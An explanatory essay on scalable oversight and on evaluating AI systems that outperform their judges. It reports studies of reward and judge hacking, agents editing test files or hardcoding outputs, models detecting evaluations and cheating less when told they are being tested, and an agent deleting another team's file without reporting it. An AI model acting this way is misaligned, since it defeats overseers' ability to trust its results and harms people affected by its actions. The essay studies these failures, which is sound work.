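# Evaluating AI systems that outperform their judges: finding failures and certifying excellence

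## Judging work that exceeds the judge's ability

To evaluate an AI system, someone has to decide whether its work is good. This is fairly simple when that person has the right answer or could work it out, but harder when the system is better at the task than they are. Researchers call the supervision of such systems scalable oversight.

A reviewer who receives a program of several thousand lines from a model that codes better than they do can still settle some questions quickly. If the program crashes on an ordinary input, the reviewer can tell that it has a fault without understanding the rest of the code. If it sends customer data to an outside server when the instructions forbade this, it breaks the rule. Other questions stay open however long the reviewer reads. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input the reviewer did not think of, or contain a kind of security hole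 the reviewer has never seen. The reviewer also cannot rule out a better design, since it may be one they could not have come up with.

The reviewer in this example is the *evaluator*, the person, group or model that must decide whether an AI system's work is good. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the system being judged. It is the answer key for an exam question, and for the program it would include a complete list of the faults, which nobody has.

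An *objective standard* is a criterion that gives the same result no matter who applies it, such as a test, a rule or a proof checker (software that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof). The result can still be wrong. For example, a faulty program can pass a set of tests every time, no matter who runs them.

The *capability gap* is how much better the system is at the task than its evaluator. It varies from task to task. A reviewer who writes worse code than the model may still know far better what the customer wants.

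Two further terms describe how well a check works. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that the check finds. Suppose that the program has 20 flaws and the reviewer reports 10, of which 8 are real. Precision is then 8 out of 10, or 80%, and recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The reviewer can often estimate precision by following up the ten reports one at a time. Recall depends on the number 20, which is part of the ground truth that the reviewer lacks. (Studies of AI judges often count from the other side and speak of a "false positive" when a judge accepts bad work. In the terms used here, that is a missed flaw, and it lowers recall.)

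### How verdicts become rewards

A judge's verdict on a program can decide whether a company ships it. The verdict can also change the model that wrote the program, because developers train models on verdicts through reinforcement learning. In this form of trial-and-error training, the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most useful work, nobody can write a rule that computes a score, so developers ask a judge for one.

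OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. An algorithm looked for the reward function that best explained those choices, and the robot practised to score well on it. The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice, so the function had to substitute for the person's judgment on nearly all of that practice.

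Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a language model that had to follow a wide range of written instructions. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and their version has three steps:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the model trains to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, trains to predict which answer they would prefer.
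3. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the scores up.

The third step used about 31,000 requests and no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues caution that such training fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 or so contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to "human values" in general.

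In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgments replace human ones. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to make an assistant less harmful. The assistant wrote two responses to a harmful request. A model then answered a multiple-choice question about which was better under a written principle, and its choices trained the reward model. About ten principles replaced the human labels for harmfulness, though people still labeled helpfulness. Lower cost was part of the appeal. Bai and colleagues also hoped that AI supervision could keep up with systems at or above human level, which would require the supervisor to grow more capable along with the system and remain aligned with its designers' goals.

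### Why a judge's errors shape the model

Reinforcement learning optimizes only the reward, so if the judge regularly gives high marks to a certain fault, training makes that fault more common. Bai and colleagues had seen this in their earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. Human evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object.

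The grasping robot's trick is an example of *reward hacking*, earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, without doing the intended task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes. When the errors or biases are a judge's, as with the grasping robot, the more specific term is *judge hacking*. Neither term implies that the system means to deceive anyone, since training can reinforce a high-scoring behaviour that first arose by chance.

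A simple equation helps to show which errors are dangerous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the work, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases (a liking for long answers, for instance) and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average value of B rises during training. Suppose that one answer deserves 7 points and a longer one deserves 6, and that the judge adds 2 points for length. The worse answer wins, 8 to 7. Noise will also hand some victories to the worse answer, but it favours no particular kind of answer, so over many comparisons it largely cancels out. The bias pushes the same way every time.

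In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked how such exploitation grew as they trained a language model on medical and science questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and gave credit for each criterion it judged the answer to meet. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that had newly earned credit. On medical questions with a weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the rejected credits, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the three stronger models can also be wrong, though they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with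 one another. Results on a separate medical benchmark support the stronger models' assessments. The model trained with the weak judge did best on that benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost until the end of training.

Even with the stronger judge, training produced answers that covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded covering points. When strong models compared answers from before and after training, they preferred the later ones if they were given the rubric and the earlier ones without it. A judge can apply its criteria correctly and still train a worse model if the criteria leave something out.

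Models trained against a judge do not learn to exploit all of its weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, cites an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. The models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer who does not know a judge's biases cannot tell which ones a model will learn to exploit.

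A judge can also do damage without being exploited, by rejecting good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge was too doubtful about the capitals of former states. The model correctly named twelve such capitals in the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, when the model was given new questions about former-state capitals, it refused to answer 98% of those it had known. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to name, since it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

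The judge put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, but rejected the answer because the researchers had set it to accept only answers above 0.98 in order to teach caution. To confirm that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand in a grader about as lenient as the answer key. The model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Its overall accuracy and overall rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem.

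Errors without a pattern had a different effect. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The models memorised the rewarded wrong answers question by question, but on new questions they were no more likely than chance to give answers of the kind this grader would accept. These were small models on short questions, and larger systems may not behave the same way. Still, the result fits the equation above, and it means that a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm it will do in training, because a few errors about one kind of question can matter more than many scattered ones.

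### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues coined the term "scalable oversight" in 2016, when it referred to a shortage of time. They assumed that the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but cannot do so often. In their example of a cleaning robot, the right measure might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from quicker signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The research problem was to make good use of a "limited oversight budget", for example by combining a few careful inspections with many quick checks. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) gave another reason to limit requests for feedback,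 which was that a system that asked too often would be annoying.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires. They wanted supervision that would keep working after models pass human level, including when a model knows important things that its supervisors do not, or is trying to mislead them. Supervisors in this position lack the ability to judge the work, and more time may not help.

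Whether a reviewer lacks time or ability determines which remedies can work. Suppose a reviewer could judge any one program correctly in a week but has 500 of them. The reviewer can fully review a random sample, find out which quick checks tend to agree with the full review, and use those checks on the rest. Hiring more reviewers would also help. These remedies all rely on the full review being right. If the reviewer can't see a certain kind of flaw even after a week of study, the full reviews of the sample will miss it, the quick checks will look reliable because they agree with faulty reviews, and new reviewers will probably miss the flaw too. Worse, the reviewer has no obvious way to notice the problem, whereas one who only lacks time can measure a quick check's errors by looking longer.

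Evaluators who lack the ability to judge a piece of work need outside help. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Researchers can test whether such help works by sandwiching, which uses tasks where the AI is better than the supervisors but experts can still check the result.

Many recent definitions cover both problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, attributes the difficulty of human supervision to agents that act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. This broad usage is convenient, but showing that a method saves reviewers time does not establish that it can make up for what they do not know.

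In 2022, Bowman and colleagues noted that the problem was hard to study because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. By late 2026, AI systems have produced plenty of work that most evaluators could not have done. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes, software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. The new models have also built an operating system from scratch, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Some of these achievements are easier to judge than others. A proof checker can confirm the formal proof for someone who could never have written it, but no such tool exists for the overall quality of an operating system. How the models compare with people also varies by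 task. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

Judges are also now severely short of time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using in production the kind of scalable oversight methods that Bowman and colleagues had in mind.

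## Deciding what an evaluation can show

An evaluator may want to show that an AI system failed on a particular task, that it does not fail, or that its work is excellent. Each claim needs different evidence, and a result that settles one may have little bearing on the others.

Suppose an AI system writes an invoicing program, and it charges a customer twice. A reviewer can show this failure with only the invoice and the order it came from, without knowing how often the error occurs.

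The double charge disproves the claim that the program never fails, but no number of correct invoices can prove that claim, because the next one may be wrong. Most companies would accept a program that fails rarely enough. One double charge does not show whether the program meets that standard, since the error rate could be one in ten invoices or one in ten million.

To call the program excellent, the reviewer needs a standard of quality and usually something to compare it with. The reviewer can't judge excellence only by whether the program makes errors like the double charge, because an excellent program can contain a bug and an error-free one can still be slow and confusing.

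### What a clean run of tests shows

An evaluator who sees no failures can still put a limit on how often they happen. Suppose that the system fails with the same unknown probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect another. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator then asks how large p could be before a clean run became a surprise. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance:

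(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a higher rate would get through all 300 less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% may not be 95%, since it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the trials.

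The rule is an old one in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows many failures in a popular product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, so a 1% rate at a million queries a day means 10,000 failures a day. Establishing a lower limit takes many more trials, about 3,000 for one failure in 1,000 and about 300,000 for one in 100,000.

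Publicly available safety tests are much smaller than that. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight of them, including AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench. On the largest of the eight, with 2,100 prompts, its chance would be 12%. Kaur concludes that these tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

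Kaur shows that whether one observed failure tells an evaluator more than a clean run depends on the failure rates in question. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 prompts to find out whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%. A clean run is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A run with exactly one harmful answer is also more likely at the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, since a 1% rate should have produced about five. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. A reproducible harmful answer does prove that the model can give one, a possibility that no clean run can rule out.

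The formula also requires independent trials, and 300 prompts may amount to far fewer than 300 of them. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 prompts count as about 158 and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 2%. Kaur adds that an expert's hundred attempts to break a model count as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

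A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one acceptable answer does not show that the model is reliable even on that prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was close to zero when each prompt was run only a few times, and it rose with more repetitions.

Evaluators can learn more from a clean result by choosing a test that would probably have exposed the problem. Kaur gives the example of an attack by experts that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the attack also works on 85% of safe models, the factor drops to 1.5. These percentages are illustrative. To measure how often an attack works on unsafe models, an evaluator has to try it on a model known to have the problem.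 Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against them.

### When the test differs from real use

Suppose the reviewer tries the invoice program on 300 domestic orders and finds no errors, but the program gets every foreign order wrong. The 1% limit holds only for domestic orders. If most of the company's orders are foreign, the program will fail most of the time, and testing it on another 3,000 domestic orders would not reveal this. To apply the limit beyond the trials, the evaluator has to assume that they resemble real use.

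Kaur checked this assumption for AdvBench and a similar test, HarmBench, by comparing their wording with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur notes that this is partly by design, since the prompts imitate attacks and most users are not attacking anything. The prompts may be close to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

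Even realistic trials can mislead if the system recognises them as trials and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

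A model may be able to tell an evaluation from real use without behaving differently, and the evidence on whether models do behave differently is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so the evaluations made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

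A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the work as very tentative.

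When a model notices that it is being tested, evaluators need to know how this affected its behavior. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

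Running more trials does not help here, because the same change in behaviour can affect all of them. This change can complicate even the simplest claim, that the system failed in this test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has detected that a simulation has no real consequences. The failure is real, but the evaluator cannot assume it would also happen in use.

### Claims with short certificates

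Failures are often easier to demonstrate than their absence, and the computer science concept of a *certificate* helps explain why. A certificate is a short piece of evidence that lets a weak checker confirm a hard result. For example, a hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the completed grid in a minute or two. The two prime factors of a very large number are also a certificate, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains.

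In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, questions like these belong to the class NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

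"Does this program ever fail?" resembles an NP question, as long as the program runs quickly and the evaluator can recognise a failure. An input that makes the program fail is a certificate for "yes". The same input is a certificate for "no" to the opposite question, "Is this program free of errors?" A "yes" to that question has to cover every possible input, so no single input can prove it. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP, and most computer scientists believe that some co-NP questions have no short certificate for "yes".

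The claim that nothing better exists has the same structure. If a delivery company's planning software proposes a route through 60 towns, finding a shorter one shows that the proposal is not the best, but proving that it is the best requires ruling out every alternative, and that proof may be enormous. Some sweeping claims do have short certificates, such as a formal proof that a program is correct on all inputs, but an evaluator cannot count on having one.

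The analogy has limits. Complexity theory describes how much harder a family of problems gets as the problems grow, usually in the worst case. A particular program may still be simple enough to check completely. The theory also assumes that the checker never accepts a false certificate, but a human judge can accept a false claim because the argument for it is persuasive.

It also assumes an exact definition of the right answer. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of buying the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a test for that, and he could not check a supposed proof either, because it would rest on assumptions about those values. A commenter replied that this choice is not a problem in the theory's sense at all, not even a hard one, because nobody can describe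 a computation that would solve it, however long it ran.

### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

When AI does work that people could not have done themselves, how far they can rely on it depends partly on how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging is easier than producing across many domains. He wanted AI systems to take over much of the research on making AI do what people intend, while humans concentrated on judging the results.

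Many of Leike's examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate review committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept the same paper. This is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree about 62% of the time. Committees that agree can also have missed the same mistake.

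AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* applies the idea to training. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In the best tasks for training, people agree on what counts as a good solution, and a computer can check many solutions at once within seconds. The check should also track quality closely and make it possible to rank solutions. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make a task easier to verify.

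Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli takes years, though proposing it takes a moment. One of Wei's examples of an easily checked task is less convincing. A layperson can see that the photos load on a website like Instagram, but not whether the site keeps private photos private, yet Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site is working properly.

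In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition that verification is easier comes from looking at NP problems, whose solutions are easy to verify by definition. As a counterexample, Wentworth notes that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

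A commenter answered that evaluators do not have to deal with every possible program, because they can ask for a clearer one if they can't tell whether a program stops. The reply was that this strategy is less promising against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems fine to the evaluator but isn't. The commenter then argued that even if security holes are hard to find, a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm, and AI systems could supply the reports. Someone else asked how this would end, since fixing each reported problem does not show that none are left.

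Much of this disagreement is about how many faults an evaluator has to catch. The commenter thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough to make delegation work. That is reasonable when each fraud does limited damage and the culprit can expect further checks. It is much less reassuring if one missed fault could be catastrophic.

Wentworth's 2024 essay extends the objection to ordinary shopping. Wentworth suspects that most household goods are bad in ways their owners have not noticed and would have paid to avoid, and expects the same of alignment research people delegate to AI. Wentworth offers no measurements and says the idea could be tested, but that doing so would be very costly. One reader replied that a buyer with little time only needs a product that makes life better, even if a long investigation would reveal possible improvements. Both can be right, since a refrigerator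 can be useful and still be far worse than the best one.

Leike did not claim that the principle always holds. Signing your name, for instance, is easier than determining whether a signature is yours. The 2022 essay also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it in the training code. If the code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the narrower claim that evaluation is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

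Training against the evaluator's verdicts adds the risk of judge hacking, which one critic raised in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of an earlier post by Leike. Another participant illustrated the concern with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a system that picked a promising one at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, and choosing more strictly for appearance would not solve the problem. A defender of delegation objected that the same argument would count against human researchers, who also choose from a vast number of persuasive ideas. But people do not choose at random, so the comparison depends on whether an AI system's way of working also favours the truth.

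Leike replied that the evaluator does not need to recognise every good proposal. It is enough to "not accept any bad ones", because an AI system can always generate more. If the system writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are good, an evaluator who accepts two of the good ones and rejects everything else meets this standard. An evaluator who accepts all ten good proposals but rejects only 99% of the bad ones also accepts about ten bad ones, so about half of the accepted proposals are bad.

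Leike described this as caring more about precision than recall, counting the good proposals that the evaluator accepts. Recall matters more than precision if we instead count the flaws it catches, as in the definitions given earlier. The evaluator can raise some false alarms but has to catch nearly every serious flaw, and the share it catches is hard to measure without ground truth. Leike's reply therefore removes the need to identify all the excellent work, but the evaluator must still meet a demanding standard for the work it accepts. Leike thought that unaided humans would probably not meet it, and was more optimistic about humans with AI assistance.

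The table starts with tasks that are easy to judge in both respects and ends with tasks that are hard in both.

| Task | Showing a failure | Showing excellence |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a sudoku | Easy: point to a repeated digit | Easy: check the whole grid, since a correct solution cannot be improved |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | Moderate: about as much work as doing the sum | Moderate: the same work |
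| Fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger one | Easy: point to an overlap | Easy to confirm a new record, but hard to prove that nothing smaller is possible |
| Write an accurate essay | Easy once someone finds a false statement | Slow: check every statement, then judge the writing |
| Write a large program | Easy with a failing input in hand, but rare failures are hard to find | Hard: consider every input and compare designs that may not exist yet |
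| Answer the public's questions without causing rare, serious harm | Easy with a harmful answer in hand, but finding one may take many attempts | Hard: about 300,000 clean, realistic trials for a limit of 1 in 100,000, and harmless answers may still be poor |
| Choose the best refrigerator for someone | Easy if it breaks, but hard if the buyer does not know what to look for | Hard: the buyer cannot fully define "best" |
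| Devise a diet that improves public health | Hard: may take years of study | Hard: takes years of study and comparison with other diets |

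## Catching failures with tests, rules and consistency checks

The easiest failures to prove are breaches of an objective standard. For software, the usual standard is a set of unit tests, which each run one piece of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. A failed test usually means that the program is wrong, but sometimes the error is in the test. Suppose the instructions for the invoicing program are to round tax to the nearest cent, and the tax on one order comes to 2.5 cents. A program that rounds down to 2 will fail a test that expects 3, although the instructions allow both. A reviewer can usually settle such a case quickly by looking at the input, output and expected output side by side.

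A passed test shows that the program gives the expected output on that input, but not how it got that output or whether it handles other inputs correctly. A program could pass every test by storing the tested inputs with their expected outputs, without calculating anything.

An answer key does the same for questions with a single correct answer. If the key is right, a mismatch proves that the answer is wrong, as long as the grader recognises equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. A match proves the answer is right, but the system may have guessed it.

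Evaluators can check whether an agent broke a prohibition, such as "do not send customer data to outside servers", without having an expected output to compare against. One forbidden action in the log proves a breach, however good the rest of the work is. A clean log is weak evidence of quality, since an agent that did nothing would also have one. It also does not rule out harm, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance.

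### Passing a test without doing the task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave AI agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. An agent could write the expected outputs into its program or edit the file that held the tests. The study tried to detect cheating with tests hidden from the agents, an AI judge, and a check for changes to the test file, and compared the results with human review. The AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added very little.

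A hidden test should expose a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests. But a genuine attempt with a bug can fail the same hidden test, so the failure does not show whether the agent cheated.

Evaluators can also plant shortcuts in a test and check whether an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks, using software to detect when an agent takes a planted shortcut. This avoids relying on human inspection or AI judges, both of which make mistakes. But it catches only agents that take a planted shortcut, and an agent may find one that the designers did not know about.

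AI agents need little encouragement to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt.

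These results complicate Leike's suggestion that an evaluator can reject bad proposals and wait for better ones. If the agents share a record of their work, others can learn a rejected cheat from it, so the evaluator may also have to remove the cheat from the record.

An agent can also pass an honestly written and run test because it had help it would not have in real use. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this solution contamination. Its reviewers searched the records of past evaluations and found cases on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. If a project fixed the bug years ago, the fix may be online, and an agent that copies it will pass the tests. The code works, but the result is poor evidence that the agent could fix a new bug. People confirmed each case NIST reported, though its search tool may have missed others.

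### Catching agents that break the rules

If the rules ban such shortcuts, taking one is a provable failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An AI monitor reads the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and flags breaches. The institute refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor can still miss cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

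All five leading models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an evaluator can't rely on asking a model whether it followed the rules.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or by crossing a boundary.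 In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A check that measured only free space would have passed this agent. To catch the failure, an evaluator would have to consider the other team in advance or look at what the agent deleted. Some kinds of cheating are also easier to prove than others. Anyone who reads the log can confirm that an agent edited the scorer, but people may disagree about whether an agent undermined its own goal.

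The models' scores, each an average over the 25 scenarios, vary enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little, but the difference between 4% and 63% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

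A high score is more informative than a low one because it means that the model cheated repeatedly on tasks that other models mostly completed or abandoned without cheating. A low score does not show that a model does its tasks well, and it may not even show that the model would behave as well in real use, because models can readily distinguish tests from ordinary work.

### Right answers by the wrong method

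On science and mathematics questions, a model can get the right answer without using the skill the question is meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this solution hacking. They count a solution as hacked if it replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. They don't count an unusual method as hacking if experts would accept it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

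One of Ren and colleagues' problems gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, checked which nearby odd numbers were prime, and multiplied runs of six until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test.

The model's answer is certainly correct, however, because a number has only one set of prime factors. Someone who needed only the six primes could use it. The method matters if the evaluator wants to use the result as evidence that the model can do number theory, or that it would succeed when the answer is further from an easy estimate. Other shortcuts are worse, such as remembering a plausible chemical compound and checking that it fits the clues without ruling out the alternatives.

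A panel of three AI models judged, without seeing the answer key, whether solutions were hacked. Counting both correct and incorrect answers, it flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among correct answers to the competition and expert questions, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model.

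To test the panel, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It flagged 61% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked (its recall) and 17% of the others. Its precision in this sample works out to about 66%. Because only one expert labeled each solution, we can't tell how often another expert would have disagreed.

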